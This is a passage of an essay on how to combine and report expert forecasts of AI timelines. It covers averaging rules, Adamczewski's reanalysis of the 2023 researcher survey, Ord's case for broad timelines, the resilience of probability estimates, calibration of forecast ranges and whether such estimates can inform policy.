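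The more basic problem with averaging years in this survey is that each answer of "never" counts as 100 million years. The mean time to a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because a person who says "never" contributes a probability of roughly 0% in every year of interest, whether the team records "never" as 100 million years or a billion. Grace and colleagues, who averaged probabilities, report that the exact number used for "never" made no difference to their analysis.

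### Extreme probabilities

Analysts can also combine probabilities for a single year in several ways. Given forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. A popular alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds. The odds here are 1/99 and 1/9, and their product is 1/891. The square root of that is about 1/29.8, which is a probability of 3.2%.

If the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Supporters of the geometric mean like this sensitivity because someone who says 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 may have strong evidence, which barely affects the ordinary mean.

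The rule works only if people mean their extreme answers. The next table applies three rules to five invented forecasters who give probabilities for the same year:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 90% | 29% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 90% | 29% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 0%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 90% | 29% | 10% | 0% |
| 0%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 100% | 31% | 10% | Undefined |

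If one of five forecasters answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds is 0%, unless another answers 100%, in which case the calculation multiplies zero by infinity and has no result. Answers of 0% and 100% were common in the survey, and many fitted curves came too close to those values for a computer to tell the difference. Computers also store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near one, so they round a probability extremely close to 100% to exactly 100% but keep an equally extreme low one above zero. This biases the combined forecast upward.

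An analyst can still use the rule by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, a technique called winsorizing, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement chosen. In the third row of the table, replacing 0% with 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% gives 17%, 11% or 7.5%. Adamczewski considered this too subjective for a headline figure, but he did use it for a comparison. For HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean gave roughly the same results as the geometric mean of odds with every answer below 10% raised to 10% and every answer above 90% lowered to 90%. So the original analysis in effect disregarded much of what the most confident respondents said. He finds that hard to justify, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

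People also disagree about whether the geometric mean of odds makes sense in principle. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that it can break the rules of probability. Suppose three experts divide the future into three periods, and each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the combined forecast should be one third for each period. The geometric mean of odds gives about 32.5% to each, which adds up to only about 97%.

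The essay argues that the ordinary mean is right when one expert is reliable and nobody knows which. One reader replied that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another answered that sometimes the tenth person is the only one who has looked up the facts, and that nobody can distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone. Commenters also reported that on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, both the median and the average of log-odds consistently beat the mean of probabilities.

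That is evidence against using the mean, but it has limited relevance here. People on a forecasting platform get feedback on their answers, so their extreme forecasts probably deserve more trust than a 0% answer in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

### Why Adamczewski chose the median

The median has a convenient property: it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. Adamczewski believed this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. The argument is short. The median probability for 2073 is at least 50% if at least half of the people give 50% or more by 2073. Those are the same people whose own 50% date is 2073 or earlier, so the median 50% date is also 2073 or earlier. The argument works for any year and any percentage. (With an even number of people, the usual practice of averaging the middle two answers can separate the results slightly.)

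The median can also handle answers of 0%, 100% and "never", because it depends only on how many people are above or below the middle. But it can be unstable when a group is split into two camps. If 49 people say 5% and 51 say 95%, the median is 95%. If two people switch from 95% to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the mean only moves from 51% to 49%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two camps, one near 0% and one near 100%. The HLMI answers are less polarized.

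In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it. In the early years, most people give low probabilities, and a minority who give high ones pull the mean up. In the late years, a minority who still doubt that the milestone will arrive pull the mean down. The median doesn't depend on how far either minority is from the majority, so its curve is steeper, which implies more certainty about when the milestone will arrive.

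Under the original rule, which takes the mean, the merged result with equal weights would lie halfway between the two separate mean curves. By 2048, the HLMI curve is at about 51% and the FAOL curve at about 19%, so the merged mean would be about 35%, compared with 20% for the merged median. Going from HLMI alone to the merged median therefore lowers the 2048 probability from about 51% to 20%, and about half of that drop comes from using the median instead of the mean. By 2110, the merged mean would be 65%, whereas the merged median passes 80% in 2103.

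The middle of the curve is much less sensitive. With linear interpolation between the published points, the merged mean reaches 50% in about 2080, compared with 2073 for the median.

Adamczewski rated each of his changes by how much it mattered and how confident he was in it:

| Change | Effect on the results or their message | His confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal | High |
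| Median instead of mean | High | Very low |
| Merging HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |

He is most confident about the change that matters least. He calls the mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only for convenience, so "20% by 2048" depends heavily on a choice he barely defends. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his report to anyone interested in these tradeoffs, and AI Impacts plans to use his code for later rounds.

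### Whether tasks and occupations belong in one curve

Adamczewski wants to merge the answers about tasks and occupations partly to prevent selective citation, since a merged curve leaves writers with only one date to quote. However, merging also hides the gap between the two, which is the survey's most surprising result.

A better argument for merging is that it can limit the error. Nobody knows which question draws out researchers' considered opinion. The HLMI group may have thought too little about the hardest jobs, and the FAOL group too much. If so, the considered 50% date lies somewhere between 2047 and 2110. The midpoint would then be wrong by at most 32 years, while either group's date alone could be wrong by up to 63.

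Adamczewski also argues that Grace and colleagues were inconsistent. They kept HLMI and FAOL apart but merged the answers of people who named years with those of people who gave probabilities, even though the format also made a large difference. If framing effects are a reason not to merge, he argues, they should have reported the formats separately too. This argument is only partly convincing, because the two formats clearly ask about the same event, while it is disputed whether the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) do.

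If HLMI and FAOL are different events, the merged curve is hard to interpret. An equal-weight mean gives the chance that an event picked by coin toss has happened, which isn't a useful forecast of either one. Differences in definition can matter a great deal. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or has a comparably profound effect.

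Still, the objection is weaker for HLMI and FAOL than for two unrelated events. If HLMI implies FAOL, FAOL must be at least as probable as HLMI, but the median probabilities for 20 years ahead were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* develops a general method for finding the coherent set of probabilities closest to the ones people gave. If closeness is measured by the sum of squared changes, the result here is 16% for both events, the average of the two medians.

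So someone can defend an equal-weight average without believing that the two events are identical, as long as one implies the other and both answers are equally suspect. The defense fails if respondents thought an occupation involves more than tasks, because then the two answers never conflicted. It is also weaker the more seriously the HLMI group took its instruction to assume that science continues without disruption.

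### Errors that merging cannot remove

If every framing produces dates that are too late, the average will be too late as well. The 2016 forecasts about publishable theorems may be an example. The two formats gave a 10% and a 5% chance that AI would routinely prove such theorems within ten years, so any weighted average is between 5% and 10%. If AI has now reached that milestone, no way of merging the formats could have produced a good forecast.

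The surveyed researchers work in the same field and read many of the same papers, so they are likely to share errors. The gap between answers to two framings doesn't show how large those errors are, because the answers can be nearly identical and both be decades off.

The result also depends on which questions the survey happened to include. The next table shows roughly how the merged mean changes with the weights:

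| Weights | Chance by 2048 | Chance by 2110 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL equally | 35% | 65% |
| In proportion to the number of answers | 41% | 71% |
| FAOL counted twice | 30% | 60% |

Equal weights are neutral only between the questions that AI Impacts chose to ask. If it had asked about occupations in two slightly different ways and given all three questions equal weight, the result would have been close to the last row, even though nobody would have learned anything new about AI or researchers' opinions. An analyst who picks the weights after seeing the answers could also steer the result, so it would be better to set them in advance.

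### Is there a single opinion to recover?

In a footnote, Adamczewski concedes that it may be wrong to describe the spread of answers as disagreement among experts, since much of it comes from framing. "Purists", he writes, might prefer to say that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". Merging the answers means something different if opinion is undefined than if it is unstable.

If opinion is unstable, each researcher has a considered view but the wording of the question shifts her answer away from it, so merging several wordings can bring the estimate closer to that view. If opinion is undefined, she has no particular date in mind until someone asks, and the question helps to create her answer. The merged curve then only summarizes how researchers responded to one mixture of questions, and a curve from a different mixture would represent their opinion equally well.

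An experiment could help to tell these apart. Researchers would answer a question about either tasks or occupations, see the other question, and then take time to reconcile their answers. If most people ended up with similar dates whichever question came first, there would be a considered opinion to estimate. If their final dates still depended on the order, "undefined" would be the better word.

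Grace and colleagues write that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, even the combined answer to any one question is probably not an accurate guide. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate in other contexts.

Adamczewski thinks that the separate results should stay available, but that a useful summary has to combine them. That seems reasonable for a survey, because the team can't go back to thousands of people and ask them to resolve their contradictions. But the merged curve therefore averages over mistakes that many respondents might have corrected if asked.

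### How one person can combine her own answers

A single forecaster doesn't have this difficulty, because she can question herself. She can answer in both formats, see where her answers conflict, revise them, and average them only where she can't explain the remaining difference.

Suppose she names 2036 as her 50% year and 2066 as her 90% year. A week later, without looking at those answers, she gives probabilities for 2036, 2046 and 2066. Drawing a straight line between her two dates lets her compare the formats:

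| | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the years she named | 50% | 63% | 90% |
| From the probabilities she gave | 30% | 50% | 76% |
| Average without any revision | 40% | 57% | 83% |

She could stop there, with a median year of about 2042. But when she looks at the conflict, she realizes that naming years had led her to assume that the milestone would arrive at some point. In fact she thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will, and she had allowed for this when she gave probabilities. She therefore multiplies the first row by 0.8:

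| | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the years she named, revised | 40% | 51% | 72% |
| From the probabilities she gave | 30% | 50% | 76% |
| Average after revision | 35% | 50% | 74% |

Most of the conflict between her answers is gone, and her median year is now 2046. If she had averaged her answers without revising them, she would have kept half of a mistake that she was able to find. Her estimates for 2036 still differ by ten points, and she can't explain why, so she averages them. The method of averaging hardly matters for numbers like these. The mean of 30% and 40% is 35.0%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 34.8%.

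Her answers may also conflict because she misread a cumulative question, or because she pictured a laboratory demonstration in one format and a product on sale in the other. If she can't decide which answer reflects her view, she should leave both unchanged and average them.

Revising answers before averaging them makes sense because averaging doesn't generally remove contradictions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives an example in which a judge assigns a 60% chance to two things both happening and a 0% chance to one of them. Averaging the judge's answers with other people's still produces an incoherent result.

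The order of scaling and averaging can also change the answer. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts. Amira gives a 50% chance that the next pandemic will come in a certain year and a 10% chance that it won't. Benito gives 20% and 60%. Neither pair adds up to 100%. If we scale each expert's numbers to add up to 100% and then average them, the chance of a pandemic is 54%. If we average first and then scale, it is 50%. Amira might also be able to tell which of her two numbers was the slip, which can't be worked out from a formula.

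Indirect evidence from AI systems suggests that comparing answers improves coherence more than averaging them does. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked language models for probabilities about an asset's return on the next day. Asking about all the related outcomes together removed nearly all of the incoherence, while averaging brought only modest gains. People may behave differently, and an answer can become coherent without becoming more accurate. A forecaster should answer the two formats separately before comparing them, because if she fills them in side by side, she could simply copy one answer from the other.

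She can use the same procedure for tasks and occupations. If she thinks that machines able to do every task could also do every job, she should revise her dates until her date for occupations is no later than her date for tasks. Otherwise she should keep the two curves separate.

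## Reporting a range instead of a date, and whether the numbers can guide decisions

A forecaster who has combined her answers into one curve still has to decide how much of it to report. Many name only a year. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that most people should instead spread their probability over a wide span of years and plan for the whole span.

Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because most work on making AI go well has to take effect before then. His median is 2038. His 80% range starts three years after the essay, by which time he gives transformative AI a 10% chance of having arrived, and ends about a century after the essay, when the chance reaches 90%.

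His main argument is that smart, well-informed people still disagree about AI timelines. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally informed colleagues are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, when they do about half the time. Suppose her 80% range is 2028 to 2032 and an equally informed colleague's is 2045 to 2065. If she weights both views equally, her new range runs from about 2029 to about 2062.

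This depends on whom she counts as equally informed. One reader of the essay, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, said that deferring to other experts didn't change his forecast much. He also publishes numbers close to his view before deferring to anyone, because otherwise forecasters might defer to forecasts that had already been adjusted to match other people's.

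Ord also points out that many forecasters already have wide ranges, including those known for short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. That range is a good reason not to treat his median as a precise prediction, but it is weaker evidence that everyone should have a wide range, since forecasters can all be too uncertain.

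Ord's definition may make his range wider. Readers noted that his examples of civilizational change, such as AI able to take over the world and AI that makes half of all people unemployable, could arrive years apart. Ord replied that he knew of no sharper definition that would serve the same purpose. A milestone that is easier to check, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, would make the forecast depend on the hardest 1% of those jobs, and people would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline they care about. That is a fair reason to accept some vagueness when planning, but the vagueness makes his range harder to compare with other people's.

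### Planning for the whole range

A single year can mislead people even if it is an accurate median. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five years", and would dismiss the forecaster if that year passed without incident. He prefers to say "we don't know", as he did again in a July 2026 interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

In that interview he warned that a government minister might take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. He compared the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. They will take more than a year to finish but could save the town if there is time.

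Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more, such as building organizations, founding research fields and writing books. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving before then. The book's expected value therefore falls by only about 20%. If it would otherwise do twice as much good as the best short project, it is still the better choice.

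The main reply is that decisions depend on more than probabilities. The reader who gave a 50% chance within five years argued that most people should focus on short timelines even if the range is wide, because early arrival is more dangerous and fewer people are preparing for it. He also thinks it is easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then. He expects most work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI comes later, and thinks the reverse is less true.

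Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, defines the *leverage* of a piece of work as the good it would do if AI arrived at a given time. People can compare plans by multiplying the probability of each arrival time by the leverage. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance of arrival within three years and a 40% chance of arrival three to ten years from now, and thinks her work would do three times as much good in the first case. Work aimed at early arrival then scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and work aimed at later arrival scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should prepare for early arrival even though it is less likely.

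However, her choice can depend on the question format. If a different format led her to say 10% instead of 20%, the early case would score only 0.3, and she should switch.

Forethought also doubts that leverage is always highest for short timelines. With more time, people can raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought compared full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimated that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

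Forethought concluded that work to prevent a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes automated in 2 to 10 years. Within that range, people who can start work immediately should focus on the earlier years and funders on the later ones. Work to improve the future in other ways probably has the most leverage if automation takes more than 10 years. These estimates depend on many guesses about politics and technology, including how much influence China will have, so they are no more reliable than the timelines.

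Ord accepts that work on short timelines has special advantages. In the interview, he said people should specialize, so that somebody prepares for each plausible arrival time without any one person having to prepare for all of them. Someone well placed to achieve something now should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

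### What one median can hide

When a group publishes one median year, readers can't tell how uncertain each person is, how much the members disagree, or how much the answers depend on the question and the day. Suppose three invented forecasters each name a median year, name it again two weeks later with no major news in between, and also give probabilities for set years, from which someone works out another median:

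| Forecaster | 80% range | Median, naming years | Two weeks later | Median, giving probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028–2050 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Ben | 2030–2090 | 2036 | 2035 | 2044 |
| Chloe | 2035–2150 | 2050 | 2056 | 2066 |

Averaging each person's first answers in the two formats gives medians of 2033, 2040 and 2058, so the group's median is 2040. The group's median would be the same if all three people had answered 2040 every time and been nearly certain of it.

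The group could instead publish something like this:

> As of December 2026, our median year for AI that can do every job is 2040. The forecaster in the middle of our group gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 2030 and 2090. Our individual medians run from 2033 to 2058. Our group median also changed with the question, from 2036 when we named years to 2044 when we gave probabilities. When we named years again two weeks later, our individual medians had moved by one to six years.

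This takes only a few more sentences, and each number has a different use. Readers can use the 80% range to decide how long a period to prepare for. The disagreement between forecasters means they could learn something by comparing arguments. The gap between formats suggests that some forecasters have contradicted themselves and could fix the inconsistency, and the two-week changes show how much they might gain by averaging their own answers.

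An average curve shows more than a median, but it can't replace a reported range. Suppose ten people each give a 10% chance to each of the next ten decades. Ten others are each certain of the decade, but each picks a different one. Both groups have the same average curve, although only the people in the first group are uncertain. The merged estimate from the 2023 researcher survey has a similar problem, because it blends disagreement between researchers with differences between questions.

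With only three people, it is hard to separate the gap between formats from day-to-day noise. Ana's two medians differ by four years, but her answer moved by two years in a fortnight anyway. In a large group, most of the noise would cancel out, so an eight-year gap between formats would be good evidence of a framing effect.

### A range of probabilities, or one number and its resilience

A forecaster can be unsure about a probability as well as about a date. "Probably between 2030 and 2060" is a range of years, and a forecaster who gives it may still have an exact probability for each year. "25% to 45% by 2032" is a range of probabilities for a single year. Ord recommends giving a range of years, but his advice doesn't cover what to do when a forecaster is unsure of the probability for 2032.

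One option is to report an imprecise probability, which means giving a range without picking a number inside it. Defenders of this approach say that an exact number is unjustified if nobody can explain why it should be 35% and not 36%. A critic could answer that a forecaster torn between two theories, one implying 25% and the other 45%, should take a weighted average. But the forecaster would then have to justify the exact weights, which may be just as hard.

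The more practical objection is that a range of probabilities doesn't always settle a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $40 and is worth $100 if the milestone arrives by 2032 and nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability is above 40%. Someone whose range is 25% to 45% can't tell whether to buy it, because it is worth buying at the top of her range but not at the bottom.

Readers may also misunderstand the range. Some people use "30–50%" to mean that their estimate would probably fall within that range if they thought for longer, which is compatible with having an exact probability now.

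*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends giving a single number and saying how far you would expect it to move with more work. For example, a forecaster could give a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year and add that she would expect her estimate to move by 6 percentage points if she spent another five hours on the question. A probability is *resilient* if more evidence or thought would hardly change it. The 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads is very resilient. You might also give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town you have never heard of, but a few seconds of searching would move that estimate close to 0 or 100%.

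A forecaster shouldn't know in advance which way her estimate will move. So if she is at 12% and says "I'd expect to move by 6 points", she has to mean something like an equal chance of ending up at 6% or 18%.

Lewis objects to rounding 12% to "roughly 10%" because it throws away information. It lowers the estimate by a sixth, and that error carries over into any calculation that uses the estimate. He cites forecasting research in which rounding probabilities into seven bins significantly worsened even mediocre forecasters' scores, though typical forecasters' Brier scores worsened by only about 1%.

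Knowing how resilient an estimate is makes it easier to decide about the precaution. Suppose the forecaster says 35% and expects a week of study to move her estimate to 25% or 45% with equal probability. If she has to decide today, she shouldn't buy, because the expected benefit is $35 and the cost is $40. But if the study moved her to 45%, she would buy and gain $5 on average. That has a 50% chance of happening, so the week of study is worth up to $2.50. For a decision worth billions, the same calculation could justify a lot of research.

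One objection is that people treat a precise number as a sign of expertise. A reader told Lewis that if he said "12.4%" to someone in a pub, they would assume he knew a lot about Sudan, even if he had read nothing. Lewis replied that if listeners will anchor on whatever number they hear, it might as well be the most accurate one available. That's a decent answer for readers who see the whole statement, but journalists may quote only the number.

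The statement of resilience is also a guess, and people may be bad at making it. But forecasters can test it within weeks, unlike a probability for AGI. A forecaster can write down how far she expects her estimate to move, spend the five hours, and see whether it usually moves about that far.

Some forecasters already report something similar in words. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". This is a useful warning, but readers can't tell whether he might move to 25% or to 10%.

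Forecasters who use Lewis's method for AI timelines also need to say how much their probability might move without any new evidence or thought. The invented forecaster from the start could say, "I'd put it at 35% by 2032. If you asked me next week I might say anything from 25% to 47%, and a month of study would probably move my settled view by about 10 points either way." This seems more useful than a range of probabilities alone, because readers who need one number can use the 35% and judge from the rest how much to trust it.

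### How accurate stated ranges have been

If people's 80% ranges are well calibrated, the truth should fall inside about 80% of them. Nobody can check this for AGI yet, but near-term forecasts provide some evidence. In 2025, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini found that people forecasting AI tended to be overconfident.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. They could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about a third did so:

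| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
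| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of all the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to 80%. The ranges were somewhat too wide on three of the benchmarks and much too narrow on revenue. The figure for OSWorld may be slightly off because Epoch AI later corrected that outcome from 66.3%.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because the roughly 900 ranges covered only seven outcomes, and everyone who forecast revenue was surprised by the same boom. People who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't. The results cover only about one year, and someone who can judge how far a test score might move in that time may have little idea how uncertain to be about the next thirty years.

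Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with people who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. The difference was tiny compared with the spread of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

The result doesn't show that both groups' timelines are equally good, because people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil, whose timelines are much longer than Lifland's. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think progress on benchmarks indicates progress toward HLMI. The respondents also weren't a cross-section of opinion, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Still, the result is a reason not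 to choose between short and long timelines by who predicted 2025 better.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

Some critics think governments shouldn't use even carefully reported probabilities to make decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this argument about estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They don't object to such estimates in academic research or private decisions, but they argue that governments have to justify costly policies to the people who will bear the costs, and that citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't do that.

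Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but there is no comparable model of AI. The third way is to trust a forecaster's judgment because of her track record, but they argue that success at predicting elections or wars is no evidence of skill at predicting something so different.

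They add that ordinary scoring can't catch people who exaggerate tiny risks. Their example has one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that he never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, the first would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, mostly because luck on other questions hides the difference. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, still far more than anybody could collect about AI.

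The demand for justification applies fully to AI timelines. A government that restricted AI because of a median estimate of 2030 would also have to explain where 2030 came from. The lack of a good model is a problem here too. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain, which is the approach behind Cotra's model.

But timelines rest on better evidence than extinction estimates do. Forecasters can measure how quickly AI is improving and check their predictions every year, as the 2025 survey did. Ord points out, though, that even if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing on trend, nobody knows what length would amount to AGI. The argument about tiny risks also matters less for timelines, because it applies to the first few years of a timeline but not to a median.

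Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people can't avoid estimates by refusing to state them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. A government that does nothing about AI also relies on an estimate that the risk is too small or too distant to justify action, and nobody can check that estimate unless it is stated.

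Hickman's own example shows how numbers make it possible to check a forecast. In it, a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. These numbers contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's total. If the skeptic had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be worrying, no one could have found the mistake. But the mistake also shows how easily a made-up number can look more carefully considered than it is.

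Hickman's reply is weaker on framing. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the estimates might change if someone repeated the exercise later or framed the questions differently. Hickman answered that changes over time are a strength because forecasts should respond to news. For instance, the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the invasion in February 2022. But this doesn't justify changes caused by wording, such as the college graduates' shift from 5% to 1 in 15 million, because the graduates had learned nothing new about AI.

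Uncertainty doesn't favor inaction either. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Englander agreed that the forecasts are unreliable but asked how the two could then be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

To follow that advice, a government still needs numbers, but they may not need to be very stable. It can work out how high a probability would justify a policy, then check whether the answers to different wordings fall on the same side of that threshold. In the 2023 researcher survey, the average probability by 2048 was about 51% when the question was about tasks and 19% when it was about occupations. Both answers justify a precaution worth taking at 10%, so the government can go ahead without settling which wording is right. If the precaution is worth taking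 only at 35%, just the answer about tasks justifies it, and it would be better to find out what the researchers meant before spending the money.
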